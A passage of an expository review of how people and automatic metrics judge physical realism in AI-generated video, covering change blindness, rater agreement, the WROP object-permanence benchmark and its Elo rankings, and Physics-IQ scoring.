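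Viewers did better in first person, which is surprising because the camera moves more and makes faults harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generators are trained on less first-person footage and handle the moving viewpoint poorly. The expert annotations fit this explanation, since experts marked more faults per clip in first person (1.56 against 1.28) and rated them slightly more severe.

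*PhysicalRealismBench*, a rival benchmark from the AI company Reka, raises the more basic objection that the real and generated clips in this design share only a first frame and differ in much more than physics. Whether a clip is physically realistic then becomes hard to separate from whether it is generated. Reka makes this point about the automatic judges that took the same test, but it applies equally to people. A viewer who dislikes the waxy look of a hand may reject the clip without noticing that the cup has disappeared. Reka's remedy is to pair each violation with a version of the same scene that differs only in the violation, much as Baillargeon paired her possible and impossible events. If viewers did use the general look of a clip, then J overstates how well they see physical faults.

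### Vision-language models on the same clips

Ten vision-language models, which take in video and answer in text, did much worse than the untrained viewers. Their best J was 19.1% on third-person clips and 9.8% on first-person clips. Most of the models labeled nearly every clip realistic, including clips in which objects passed through each other.

Seeing more frames did not help two of the models much, even though a model that samples one frame a second can easily miss a cup that vanishes for a third of a second. When the researchers raised the rate for Gemini 3.0 Pro from one frame a second to ten, its J on third-person Kling clips fell from 13.7% to 8.1%. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing from 48 frames instead of 12. Letting models reason at length before answering added no more than two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think the part of the model that encodes the images may lose the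 details, in which case more reasoning could not recover them.

The explanations were often wrong too. In one clip, the experts noted that a block of ice sprayed water for no visible reason and grew as it melted. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed the error at the wrong time and cited a shadow that was not there. So when an automatic judge only labels a clip "unrealistic", it can be right by accident. These models were current around the start of 2026, so the exact scores will soon be out of date.

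### Ratings on a scale

Having experts review clips in slow motion is expensive. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) instead asked 459 people to rate clips from 1 to 5. Eight generators each made one clip for each of 250 prompts, using a supplied first frame, for a total of 2,000 image-to-video clips. The prompts state the expected outcome, for example that a ball reaches the edge of a table and falls off, so that raters know what should happen.

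One of the ratings is for persistence, meaning whether objects keep their appearance, shape and existence throughout the clip.

| Generator | Persistence (1–5) | Solid-body physics (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-27B-A14B | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| Veo 3.1 | 3.42 | 3.12 |
| OmniWeaving | 3.34 | 2.98 |
| Cosmos-14B | 3.20 | 2.81 |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 2.78 | 2.58 |
| Cosmos-2B | 2.77 | 2.53 |
| LTX-2.3-22B | 2.72 | 2.62 |
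| LTX-2-19B | 2.48 | 2.46 |

No generator scores close to 5. A score of 3.50 is hard to interpret, though, because a clip of a cup slowly changing shape and a clip of a cup disappearing could both get a 3. The scale is better for comparing generators than for measuring how often objects vanish.

The table has some bearing on the argument about scale, because in both families with a large and a small version, the larger one scored higher (3.50 against 2.78 for Wan, and 3.20 against 2.77 for Cosmos). These comparisons isolate the effect of size somewhat better than comparing Sora with Sora 2, but the two Wan models also differ in design.

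Much of the work in PhyGround went into making the raters dependable. Each rated about 13 clips on average, to limit fatigue, whereas the 12 annotators of an earlier benchmark, VideoPhy-2, labelled about 1,700 each, according to Lin and colleagues. Raters had to use a desktop computer, complete a short training module and watch each clip at least once before rating it. They saw a random selection of clips in random order, without knowing which generator had made each clip or what the researchers hoped to find. The team then discarded low-quality work in two rounds, based on how consistent each rater's scores were, how closely they matched other people's, and whether the rater distinguished between the questions and seemed to be paying attention.

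To check the result, the team split the remaining annotations in half and ranked the eight generators separately from each half. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but much weaker evidence about individual clips, because each generator's score averages 250 clips and disagreements about single clips largely cancel out. The filter had also removed some raters partly for disagreeing with their peers, which would raise agreement even if those raters were right.

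### How far raters agree

Agreement on individual clips needs a different measure. The simplest is the share of clips on which two raters give the same answer, but this can be high by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters answered at random while keeping their own overall rates of "faulty" and "sound". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

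Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every clip has a fault. Suppose two annotators each mark 93.5% of clips as faulty, the rate for first-person clips in Physion-Eval. They would agree by chance on $0.935^2 + 0.065^2$, or 88% of clips. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.18. If they had each marked half the clips as faulty, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

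A dataset in which almost everything is faulty is a poor test of whether annotators agree that a fault exists. It would be more informative to test whether they name the same fault at the same moment. Zhang and colleagues monitored agreement while training their annotators, but they publish no kappa for the finished labels, and the adjudicated labels don't show how often the first two annotators differed.

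Physics seems to be unusually hard to agree on. In *Physics Question Scene Graph*, another benchmark with human annotators, the annotators agreed least about physics. Two people can easily agree that a cup is red, but their judgment of whether a ball stopped too suddenly depends on how heavy each thinks it is. A vanished object should be easier to agree on than a wrong acceleration, once both people have noticed it.

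### Where people look

Viewers often don't notice these errors. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 adults at the University of Cambridge. Each person watched 20 five-second clips and described each in a sentence, then watched 20 more and said whether each was AI-generated. Half the clips were real, and the rest were remakes that Veo 3.1 generated from a text description and a frame of the real clip. No one saw both versions of a scene.

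People correctly judged whether a clip was real or generated 66.4% of the time. Half the clips were real, so this corresponds to a J of 33%, which is within the range for third-person clips in Physion-Eval. The two tests asked different questions, but people did about as well at spotting generated video as at spotting bad physics in it, which gives Reka's objection some support.

Gaze hardly differed between real and generated clips. The one significant difference was that pupils were larger for generated clips in the second task, but the researchers did not control brightness, which may explain it. Gaze differed more with what viewers believed: their eyes rested on more separate points when they took a generated clip for real than when they recognised it as generated. Shi and colleagues think these viewers kept searching for an anomaly, did not find one and settled on "real". But viewers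 gave their verdicts after watching, so what they happened to look at may have shaped their belief. The team also compared five gaze measures in several ways, and with that many tests one or two would probably come out significant by chance.

Two clips are more informative than the averages. In one, a burning stick pops a balloon while a stick on a rotating stand elsewhere in the picture becomes two. People who were just watching looked at the balloon and then at its remains on the table, while people searching for signs of AI looked around more widely and looked more at the stand. In the other clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball turns from green to brown. Viewers who thought this clip was real had mostly looked away from the tennis ball.

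Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people often miss visible changes in a scene, and they call this change blindness. Levin and Simons (1997), in *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures*, showed ten people a short film of two women talking, with nine deliberate continuity errors across the cuts. Only one viewer noticed any of them. When the viewers were warned and watched the film again, they found about two of the nine changes on average. In a second film, a different actor took over the only role after a cut, and about two-thirds of viewers missed the change even though they were looking straight at the actor.

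Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, found out why an interruption has this effect. They alternated two versions of a photograph with a brief blank screen between them. People often needed many alternations to find the difference, especially when it involved something of marginal interest. Without the blank, they found it almost at once. A sudden change in a still picture produces local motion that draws the eye. The blank produces motion everywhere, which masks the local motion, so the viewer has to compare the picture with memory.

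In a generated clip, a fast camera pan, a passing body or a bursting balloon can hide a change, as the blank screen does in change-blindness experiments. The man in the tan shirt in the Sora clip disappeared behind another man during a pan, so both the pan and the other man helped hide the error. Viewers can also miss slow changes when nothing interrupts their view, as Simons, Franconeri and Reimer showed in 2000 with objects that faded gradually. Morphing is often gradual, so viewers may miss it too.

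The moment of change is usually short, even when its result stays on screen for longer. In one Physion Labs clip, a towel appears in a hand at 1.6 seconds and disappears at 4.5 seconds. The towel may look right in every frame, and the only fault is its sudden appearance and disappearance. A viewer who blinks or looks at another part of the frame at those two moments just sees a hand holding a towel.

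In Physion-Eval, however, untrained viewers' J was higher for scenes with faster changes, for every generator whose results were split by speed of change. Generators probably make worse mistakes in fast scenes, and this outweighs whatever the speed hides.

### What a flat picture leaves open

Viewers cannot detect some faults even when they look at the right place at the right time. A video frame is flat, so an object can hide whatever is behind it. If a kettle blocks the spot where a cup stood, the viewer cannot tell from that frame whether the cup is behind the kettle, outside the picture or gone. The viewer has to wait until something moves, and cannot find out if the clip ends first.

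Solidity has the same problem. When two balls overlap in the picture, one may be inside the other or simply in front of it. If two balls, each 10 centimetres wide, cross two metres from the camera, one must be at least 10 centimetres nearer to pass without touching the other. The nearer ball then looks about 5% larger, or about four pixels if it is 80 pixels wide. Few people would notice that difference in a moving picture. Shadows and points of contact with the floor can help, but the generator draws those too and may get them wrong.

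This is probably why the clearest cases of interpenetration in the Physion-Eval notes can be interpreted in only one way. In one note a fork pierces a plate, and in another a finger penetrates the bread that someone is cutting. A brief overlap of a centimetre between two bodies is much harder to judge.

People may also react differently to the two kinds of error. Falck and colleagues reported in 2020 that adults do so for breaches of continuity, where an object jumps from one place to another, and breaches of solidity. A single detection rate for "physical faults" averages over the two. Separate values of Youden's J for vanishings and pass-throughs would be useful, measured on clips where both are equally large and long, but Physion-Eval breaks its results down by type of scene and not by type of fault.

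### Practices that help

The most useful addition to a study with human raters is a set of real clips as controls. Without them, researchers can't distinguish raters who notice violations from raters who are quick to suspect any clip. The controls need to resemble the generated clips in everything except the physics. Reka's matched pairs meet this requirement because the two clips in each pair differ only in the violation.

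Raters should not know which generator made a clip, because a rater who has just read that a new model "understands physics" might be generous to it. PhyGround hides the names for this reason. Raters do need to know what to look for. The Cambridge participants looked more at the doubled stick when they were searching for anomalies, and a specific question, such as whether the number of sticks stays the same, gives a rater less to search. However, the results then show what alerted raters can find. Measuring how much ordinary viewers would notice requires a separate group who haven't been alerted.

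Slow playback should help viewers notice short faults, and replaying a clip should help them notice faults away from the main action, but none of these studies measured how much. Timestamps also let other people check a reported fault. Anyone can go to 1.7 seconds and count the broccoli, whereas a comment such as "objects behave strangely" is impossible to verify.

A fixed list of faults makes raters' notes comparable if the categories don't overlap. Physion-Eval's definition of temporal coherence explicitly excludes disappearances and changes of identity, but trained annotators still put both in that category. Allowing only one category per clip makes this worse, because a clip in which a blade vanishes and a hand passes through the scissors can be recorded under only one fault. Separate yes-or-no questions about persistence, number and solidity would avoid most of the confusion.

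Several raters are better than one, but a majority vote is the wrong way to combine their judgments on faults that most people miss. Suppose each viewer catches 40% of the faulty clips and wrongly rejects 10% of the real ones, and that their errors are independent. A majority of three catches only 35% of the faulty clips, fewer than one viewer alone, though it rejects just 3% of the real ones. If one objection out of three is enough to reject a clip, the group catches 78% of the faulty clips but also rejects 27% of the real ones. In practice the gain would be smaller, because viewers tend to watch the same object in a clip and so their errors are not independent.

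It is better to let any one rater report a fault and have another person check it. An experienced reviewer who watches the video at the noted timestamp can reject most of the false alarms without losing the faults that only one person saw. Physion-Eval's third annotator did this using two sets of timestamped notes.

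## Staged scenes with hidden objects and solid barriers

Raters often disagree about a clip because nobody knows exactly what should have happened next. Researchers can remove that doubt by staging the scene themselves and fixing the correct outcome in advance. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence), a set of 150 such scenes about hidden objects and solid barriers. Each scene is a small program, written for the animation software Blender, that can render more than 10,000 versions of the scene. The team released 1.5 million clips for training and an exam of 300 questions.

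Each question uses a clip cut in half. The generator receives the first half, usually 2.5 seconds long, with a text prompt, and has to produce the second half. The correct second half is withheld from the generator. The cut always comes before the key event, so copying the supplied frames is not enough.

The prompts may make the test easier than it looks. At least three are more than 1,000 characters long, which is enough to describe the outcome as well as the set-up. The more of the outcome a prompt describes, the more the test measures instruction-following rather than object permanence.

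### What the six families vary

WROP sorts its scenes into six families, three for permanence and three for solidity.

| Family | Scenes | What varies from scene to scene |
|---|---|---|
| Moving object, fixed cover | 26 | Tunnels, windows, posts and screens; one or several objects; straight, curved or crossing paths |
| Still object, moving cover | 29 | Curtains, sliding doors, blinds, shutters and domes that hide the objects and then reveal them |
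| Containers | 35 | Drawers, boxes, carts and cups, many of which move with the object inside |
| Barriers | 20 | Walls, gates, low beams and holes that stop an object or let it through |
| Drops | 21 | Trapdoors, shelves, pins and bridges that support an object or stop supporting it |
| Collisions | 19 | Equal and unequal balls, pendulums, blocks and racks of balls |

In one of the first two families, the object moves and the cover stays still, and the other does the reverse. Containers are harder because the hidden object can move while it is out of sight, so redrawing it where it was last visible gives the wrong answer. *Benchmarking whether video world models remember off-screen change* found this weakness when it tested 23 models on 9,600 videos in which the camera turns away and comes back, for example while a cat jumps onto a bed. The models could bring objects back into view but lost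 track of what had changed in the meantime.

Many of the solidity scenes come in versions with opposite correct outcomes. A car drives toward either a wall or an open gate, or onto a bridge that is either whole or has a hole in it. A generator that stops every car would therefore get some versions right and others wrong.

"Solidity" is a loose label for the last two families. A ball that hangs in the air after its shelf has gone defies gravity, but it doesn't overlap another body. Collisions also test momentum. A poor result in either family can therefore come from physical errors unrelated to solidity.

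Within each scene, the programs randomise colour, lighting, speed, camera angle and other details that don't affect the answer. If the red ball always ran in the left lane under the same lamp, a generator trained on the scene could memorise the picture without learning the rule. A good result on a single version might also depend on a favourable camera angle. The rule is the same in every version, so a generator has to follow it to do well across all of them.

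The randomised scenes still do not look like filmed footage. *RigidBench*, another set of Blender tests, places its objects in photorealistic rooms because simple shapes on plain backgrounds look so different from natural video. A generator trained mostly on filmed footage may handle WROP's coloured balls worse than a real ball on a real table.

### Four scenes and their failures

Three coloured balls roll side by side into an opaque tunnel. All three should come out at the other end in the same lanes and colours. Google's Gemini Omni Flash produced a fourth ball and put the balls in the wrong lanes. The scene tests persistence and count together, and also shows whether two balls have swapped.

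**The ball under a cup on a turntable.** Three identical cups stand on a turntable, with a ball under the front one. The turntable rotates 180 degrees, carrying that cup to the back. The generator should then lift the back cup and show the ball. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly but lifted the cup now at the front and showed the ball under it. The WROP team concludes that Seedance tied the ball to a place rather than a cup. But a misread prompt could give the same result. If a generator took "the cup that began at the front" to mean "the front cup", it would lift the wrong cup and put a ball there because the prompt calls for one.

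In one test, a ball rolls towards three barriers in a row. The first has a hole half as wide as the ball, the second has a hole twice as wide as the ball, and the third has no hole. The ball should stop at the first barrier. In Seedance's clip it went through, and the team saw the same failure in MiniMax H3 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 Prime. This is the paper's clearest example of one solid object passing through another, because the camera angle can't explain how a ball got through a hole half its width.

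In the **pool break** scene, a cue ball hits a triangular rack of six balls, and all seven balls should scatter and still be there at the end. Gemini Omni Flash added balls to the rack in its first frames, bringing the total to twelve or more. When the cue ball hit, the purple ball at the front of the rack vanished. The paper calls this a breach of solidity, but in the terms used here it is a failure of persistence that also changes the count, because nothing passed through anything else.

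For each of these scenes and two others, the paper shows the failed clip beside a correct one from PWM-WROP, a model that the team trained on WROP clips. Six successes chosen from 300 answers show that PWM-WROP can get such scenes right, but not how often it does.

### Losing the object and losing the cause

The WROP team sorts the failures into two types. In "representation dropout", the generator makes a plausible scene but loses track of an object from earlier. The team's examples are balls that come out in the wrong lanes, the ball under the wrong cup, objects that appear from an empty area when a screen moves away, and the ball that goes through the small hole. In "causal decoupling", each event looks reasonable but the link between them is missing. One example is the pool break. In the other, a scene where a plate slides out from under a ball, Seedance removed the plate's whole stand,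 and the ball stayed in mid-air for several frames before slowly starting to fall.

The distinction is useful because the two types need different tests. A test for dropout has to hide something or give it time to change, while a test for decoupling needs a cause whose effect is known. But the paper's own examples don't fit the distinction very well. The ball at the small gate stays in view and keeps its identity, but the barrier has no effect on it, which sounds more like decoupling. The pool break contains both types, since a ball disappears when it should have moved.

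The team also based these types on the clips, without examining the generators' internal states, so "representation dropout" is a guess about what happened inside them. The team did not count how many failures were of each type.

### How a ranking comes out of pairs of clips

The WROP team ranked the generators by asking people to compare clips two at a time. A rater saw the first half of the scene and the prompt, then two continuations from unnamed models in random order, and chose the better one or "about the same". Choosing between two clips is easier than scoring one clip out of five, and it doesn't require raters to agree on what each score means.

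The team turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number for strength and assumes that the difference between two numbers determines how often one beats the other. On the scale that Arpad Elo made familiar in chess, the formula is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. A computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded choices most probable, with each tie counted as half a win for both sides. The formula depends only on differences, so the team fixed the average at 1500.

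The method can't give a finite rating to a competitor that wins every game, because a higher rating always fits the results better. The team therefore gave each model one imaginary draw, spread evenly across its opponents.

Twenty people rated the clips after scoring at least eight out of ten on a qualifying test. They answered 90% of the hidden attention checks correctly and showed no significant preference for the clip on the left. When they saw the same pair again, they gave the same answer 93.5% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.891. That kappa is high, but it measures how consistent each rater was, not whether different raters agreed.

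The raters had to judge all at once whether the clip matched the prompt, whether the motion looked natural and physically plausible, and whether objects persisted. The result is hard to interpret because a clip can win on one criterion and lose on another. Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, both released on 31 July 2026, seem to differ in this way. In Huxiu's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), reviewers gave both models the same script for a short fantasy film. H3 kept the space consistent but left out most of the instructions for individual shots, while Seedance carried out the camera moves but made the space confusing. A WROP rater comparing two such clips would have had to decide which criterion mattered more, and the recorded choice would not show how they decided.

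### The ranking

The fourteen models differ in how they use the first half of the clip. Continuation models extend it, editing models repaint it, and reference-to-video models use it only as a guide and generate the whole event from scratch.

| Rank | Model | Type | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Wan 3.0 Prime | Reference | 1723.6 | 1629–1865 |
| 1= | MiniMax H3 | Reference | 1723.6 | 1645–1838 |
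| 3 | PWM-WROP | Continuation | 1679.5 | 1604–1782 |
| 4 | Seedance 2.5 | Reference | 1649.6 | 1554–1752 |
| 5 | Runway Aleph 2 | Editing | 1518.3 | 1425–1622 |
| 6 | Wan-VACE 14B | Editing | 1506.7 | 1430–1591 |
| 7 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Editing | 1492.5 | 1404–1573 |
| 8 | Kling O3 Pro | Editing | 1471.3 | 1404–1534 |
| 9 | Grok Imagine | Continuation | 1457.0 | 1363–1555 |
| 10 | LTX-2.3 Extend | Continuation | 1453.4 | 1364–1546 |
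| 11 | Cosmos3 Super | Editing | 1409.2 | 1318–1489 |
| 12 | LTX-2.3 Dev | Editing | 1398.9 | 1297–1482 |
| 13 | HY-OmniWeaving | Editing | 1268.5 | 1159–1344 |
| 14 | MAGI-1 24B | Continuation | 1248.0 | 1137–1316 |

The table is better evidence for groups of models than for an exact order. When the team repeatedly resampled the raters and recalculated the ratings, only the top four models ever came first. The models ranked fifth to eleventh are within 109 points of each other and their intervals overlap, so their order means little. The bottom two are clearly behind most of the others.

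The order at the top could easily have been different. The ranking uses 361 judgments between distinct models, about four for each of the 91 possible pairs and 50 to 52 for each of the 14 models. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 each scored 40.5 points from 52 judgments, and PWM-WROP scored 38. If three of PWM-WROP's losses had been wins, it would probably have finished first.

Even much larger rankings can depend on a few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of judgments whose removal would change the leader of a Bradley–Terry ranking. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and removing 6 of 278 matches was enough in a tennis dataset. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most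 influential votes, and losing votes at random would have much less effect. MT-bench, which uses carefully designed questions and expert judges, was more robust, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. WROP's designed scenes may also make its ranking somewhat more robust, but its first place is a tie, and removing a single loss from either leader's record would break it.

The type of model matters more than any of this. According to the team, editing models cannot show events that come after the supplied clip, because their output covers the same stretch of time. Seven of the fourteen models are editors, and none of them placed higher than fifth in this test of predicting what happens next. One of them is Gemini Omni Flash, which added the extra balls in two of the four scenes above. Those failures are real, since an editor shouldn't add balls either, but they don't show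 how a Google model would do if it could continue the clip.

OmniWeaving ranked third of eight for persistence in PhyGround, where it worked from a first frame. Here it worked as an editor and ranked thirteenth of fourteen. The type of input may strongly affect results, but the two tests also used different scenes and competing models.

Reference-to-video models have a different advantage because they can restage the whole event instead of continuing from where the balls were when the clip stopped. The WROP team thinks this freedom helps the models produce coherent physics but makes it easier to lose the original objects and layout. In one scene, a screen was supposed to slide in front of three objects. Seedance drew an oversized screen crossing an empty part of the picture while the objects stayed partly visible beside it. Three objects then appeared from behind the screen.

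The ranking is also a snapshot of products that change quickly. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* reports that Kling 4.0 opened to all users on 15 October 2026 and that Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash followed on 5 November. Both replace versions in the table.

### Differences between the families

The team also ranked the models within each family. These are the positions of the four leaders, out of fourteen.

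| Family | Wan 3.0 Prime | MiniMax H3 | PWM-WROP | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving object, fixed cover | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Still object, moving cover | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Containers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Barriers | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Drops | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Collisions | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

PWM-WROP did well with hidden objects but came only eighth in collisions. The WROP team suggests that permanence and solidity may need different internal representations, and that its training worked better for hidden objects than for contact between bodies. MiniMax H3 won all its games in both drops and collisions.

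The evidence for this is weak. PWM-WROP came second in drops, which is a solidity family, so its results don't divide neatly into permanence and solidity. The samples are also small. Each solidity family had between 36 and 44 games, or about five or six per model, so MiniMax's perfect record in collisions is only five or six wins.

PWM-WROP's rating of 1394 in collisions corresponds to winning about two out of six comparisons. A model that wins 73% of the time, as PWM-WROP did overall, would win two or fewer out of six about 5% of the time by luck, and with six families, PWM-WROP had six chances to do so. The weakness may well be real, but showing that would take a few dozen more comparisons.

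With so few games, more than half of the 91 pairs were never compared directly within a solidity family. Their relative ratings depend on indirect comparisons, such as inferring that A is better than C because A beat B and B beat C. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that Bradley–Terry estimates can become unstable when comparisons are this sparse. Cosmos3 Super, for instance, came second in barriers and thirteenth in drops. The WROP team says these ranks show a tendency, not significant differences.

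### Why similarity to the target misleads

WROP includes the correct second half of every clip, so a program could in principle score each generated clip by how closely it matches. The team calculated several such measures but treats them as secondary. The simplest is mean squared error, which compares the two videos pixel by pixel. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in each frame.

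All of these measures have trouble with small objects. The team compared the clips at 320 × 192 pixels, or 61,440 pixels per frame. A ball 20 pixels wide covers about 314 of these, so if it vanishes, 99.5% of the frame can still be perfect. If another generator keeps the ball but rolls it a little too slowly, so that it is 20 pixels behind where it should be, the frame is wrong both where the ball should be and where it is. If the ball and the background are plain, this doubles the squared error compared with a missing ball, so the generator that broke object permanence gets the better score.

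A generator that never shows the event can benefit in the same way. An editor that faithfully repaints the opening scene gets the table, walls and lighting right, and these make up most of the image.

The results show both problems. Gemini Omni Flash had the second-lowest squared error of the fourteen models and the third-best SSIM, but human raters ranked it seventh. The raters ranked Seedance 2.5 fourth, but it had the second-worst score on both measures, probably because it restages scenes instead of continuing them. Ranking the models by LPIPS agrees somewhat with the human ranking (Spearman correlation of about 0.57), but not closely enough to replace the raters. A good score on any of these measures is not evidence that a generator kept the ball.

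### What the fine-tuned model shows

PWM-WROP is the most interesting entry in the ranking because it offers evidence on whether training can fix these faults. The team took Cosmos3-Nano, an open NVIDIA model with 16 billion parameters, and, without changing its design, trained it on 1.5 million WROP clips, using each clip once. The model learned to generate the second half of each clip from the first half and a prompt. No other model in the ranking had trained on WROP.

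PWM-WROP ranked first among the four continuation models. Its rating of 1679.5 is more than 220 points above that of Grok Imagine, the next best, which means that raters should prefer its clip about 78% of the time. Its clips were only 320 × 192 pixels, and the team enlarged them for viewing beside the other models' high-definition clips. The enlargement may have put raters off or hidden small faults, and it probably made the model's clips recognisable even without a name.

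Comparing PWM-WROP with the same model before training would show how much of this lead came from the training, but the ranking does not include that comparison. Its only other Cosmos model is Cosmos3 Super, which has 64 billion parameters according to NVIDIA, and which the team ran as an editor. Cosmos3 Super differs from PWM-WROP in size and task type as well as in training, so its eleventh place is almost no evidence of what the training achieved.

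The untuned Cosmos3-Nano appears once, in an appendix. To check that its software worked, the team deliberately overtrained a model on 64 clips, then measured how closely it and the base model could reproduce the second halves of those clips. The overtrained model came closer, as expected, since it had been trained on them. This comparison doesn't measure how often the base model loses a ball.

The team acknowledges part of the problem, writing that the continuation models also differ in architecture, so the gap between them "cannot be attributed to training alone". It calls the result preliminary evidence that training on such scenes is a viable approach, which seems about right. A lead of 220 points over the nearest rival is unlikely to be pure luck, and training on the task is the obvious explanation. The size of the gain is unknown because the model's starting score is unknown.

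The exam also gives PWM-WROP an advantage unrelated to its architecture. The model was trained on clips from an earlier rendering of the same 150 scene programs that produced the exam. The exam's colours and camera angles may be new, but the model had already seen thousands of balls roll into the same kind of three-lane tunnel, with prompts written in the same way. The other models had to interpret an unfamiliar scene and prompt, and wherever possible the team switched off the automatic prompt rewriting that some of them normally use.

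A good result under these conditions could mean that the model learned that hidden objects continue to exist, or that it learned 150 routines. To help distinguish these explanations, the team could train on 120 of the scenes and test on the other 30, or it could leave out a whole family, such as containers, and test whether training on screens and tunnels improves results there. A test on filmed scenes would show whether the skill extends beyond Blender.

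### A ranking without a failure rate

None of these results shows how often any model fails. Suppose that raters always prefer a sound clip to a faulty one and call the pair a tie when both are sound or both are faulty. If model A fails on a fraction $f_A$ of scenes and model B on a fraction $f_B$, independently of each other, A's expected score against B is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{f_B - f_A}{2}$$

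A model's score against another depends only on the difference between their failure rates. A model that fails 10% of the time scores 55% against one that fails 20% of the time, and so does a model that fails 80% of the time against one that fails 90%. Both results translate into a lead of 35 Elo points, although the first pair might be usable for rehearsing a robot's task and the second would not be. Real raters also choose between two faulty clips by how they look, which makes the score even harder to convert into a failure rate.

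In the small gate scene, for example, Wan 3.0 Prime, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5 all let the ball through, yet they hold three of the top four places. Seedance also ranks first in the barrier family, which includes that scene. A model can rank first in a family while breaking the rule the family tests, if its rivals do no better or their videos look worse.

The ratings are also relative to this group of fourteen. If every model halved its failures next year, the average would still be 1500.

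The team released the models' answers along with the exam, and raters have compared at most 52 of each model's 300 clips. Because the correct outcome is known, someone could measure each model's failure rate by going through the rest and recording whether each clip ends with the right objects, whether their number is right, and whether anything passes through a barrier. Three hundred clips would be enough to estimate the rate to within about six percentage points. RigidBench compares the objects' movements with exact three-dimensional paths from a physics simulation, so it doesn't rely on preferences.

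## Comparing generated video with a recorded outcome

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, by Motamed, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced Physics-IQ, a set of 396 eight-second videos of real experiments covering 66 scenarios. Filming real experiments avoided the mismatch between animated tests and filmed training footage. In one scenario, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a chain of dominoes, so only part of the chain should fall. Others involve liquids, mirrors or magnets, and some involve occlusion and object permanence.

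Three fixed cameras filmed each scenario twice. The generator receives the first three seconds of a recording, or only the last frame of those seconds if it can't take more than one. It usually also receives a caption that describes the scene without revealing the outcome. It then generates the next five seconds, and a program compares them with the recorded ones.

### How Physics-IQ scores a clip

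Because the cameras never move, the program can treat any pixel that changes noticeably between frames as movement. It maps the movement in the real clip and in the generated one, then divides the area where both show movement by the area where either does. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with nothing in common. The team calculates it in three ways and adds a pixel comparison:

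- Spatial IoU compares where anything moved at any point in the clip.
- Spatiotemporal IoU makes the comparison frame by frame, so timing counts too.
- Weighted spatial IoU takes account of how much movement there was at each place. A pendulum crosses the same spot many times, while a rolling ball crosses it once.
- Mean squared error (MSE) is the pixel measure that the WROP team also calculated.

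Even two real takes of the same experiment don't match exactly. Their average spatial IoU was 0.678, and their average spatiotemporal IoU was only 0.535. The team uses this agreement between takes as the ceiling:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{v_{S}}{r_{S}} + \frac{v_{ST}}{r_{ST}} + \frac{v_{W}}{r_{W}}\right) - (v_{MSE} - r_{MSE})$$

Here $v$ is the generator's average on a measure and $r$ is the average for the two real takes. A generator would score 1, or 100%, if it matched the first take as well as the second take does.

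The first results cover models from 2023 and 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5%, and Sora lowest, at 10.0%. Sora's clips were also the hardest for a vision-language model to tell from real ones, and the study became known for its finding that realistic video need not be physically correct. But Sora often cut to another shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which ruins a motion map. VideoPoet's score dropped to 20.3% when it received one frame instead of several.

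None of these scores measures how often objects vanished. The paper breaks its results down into five areas of physics, such as solid mechanics and optics, but not permanence. The evidence on permanence consists of individual clips. For example, Runway Gen 3's clip should have shown a burning match going into water, but a candle appeared from nowhere and began to burn. Motamed and colleagues saw objects appear like this in clips from several models, and they also saw objects pass into one another, but they did not count either fault.

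### Correcting the benchmark

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 reference videos and their prompts. They found 69 unclear prompts and 59 videos with movement unrelated to the physical effect being tested, such as the apparatus turning.

One prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate the ball's speed. In HunyuanVideo's version the ball stopped, which is physically possible but doesn't match the film. The new prompt specifies that the ball hits the duck, which removes the ambiguity but also gives the model part of the outcome it is meant to predict.

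Another revision affects persistence directly. When prompted for a duck sitting still on a table, Wan 2.2 added a hand that reached in and touched the duck. To discourage such intrusions, the revised prompts all state that the scene contains only the described setup and actions. That makes sense for a test of how things move, but a persistence test should count an unprompted hand as a failure, and the new wording instructs the generator to avoid it.

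The team also removed the irrelevant movement from the reference maps and replaced the formula. The new one scores each video separately and gives all four measures equal weight:

$$s_n = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{r_{MSE}}{v_{MSE}} + \frac{v_{S}}{r_{S}} + \frac{v_{ST}}{r_{ST}} + \frac{v_{W}}{r_{W}}\right)$$

Each ratio has a maximum of 1, and the final score is the average over all the videos.

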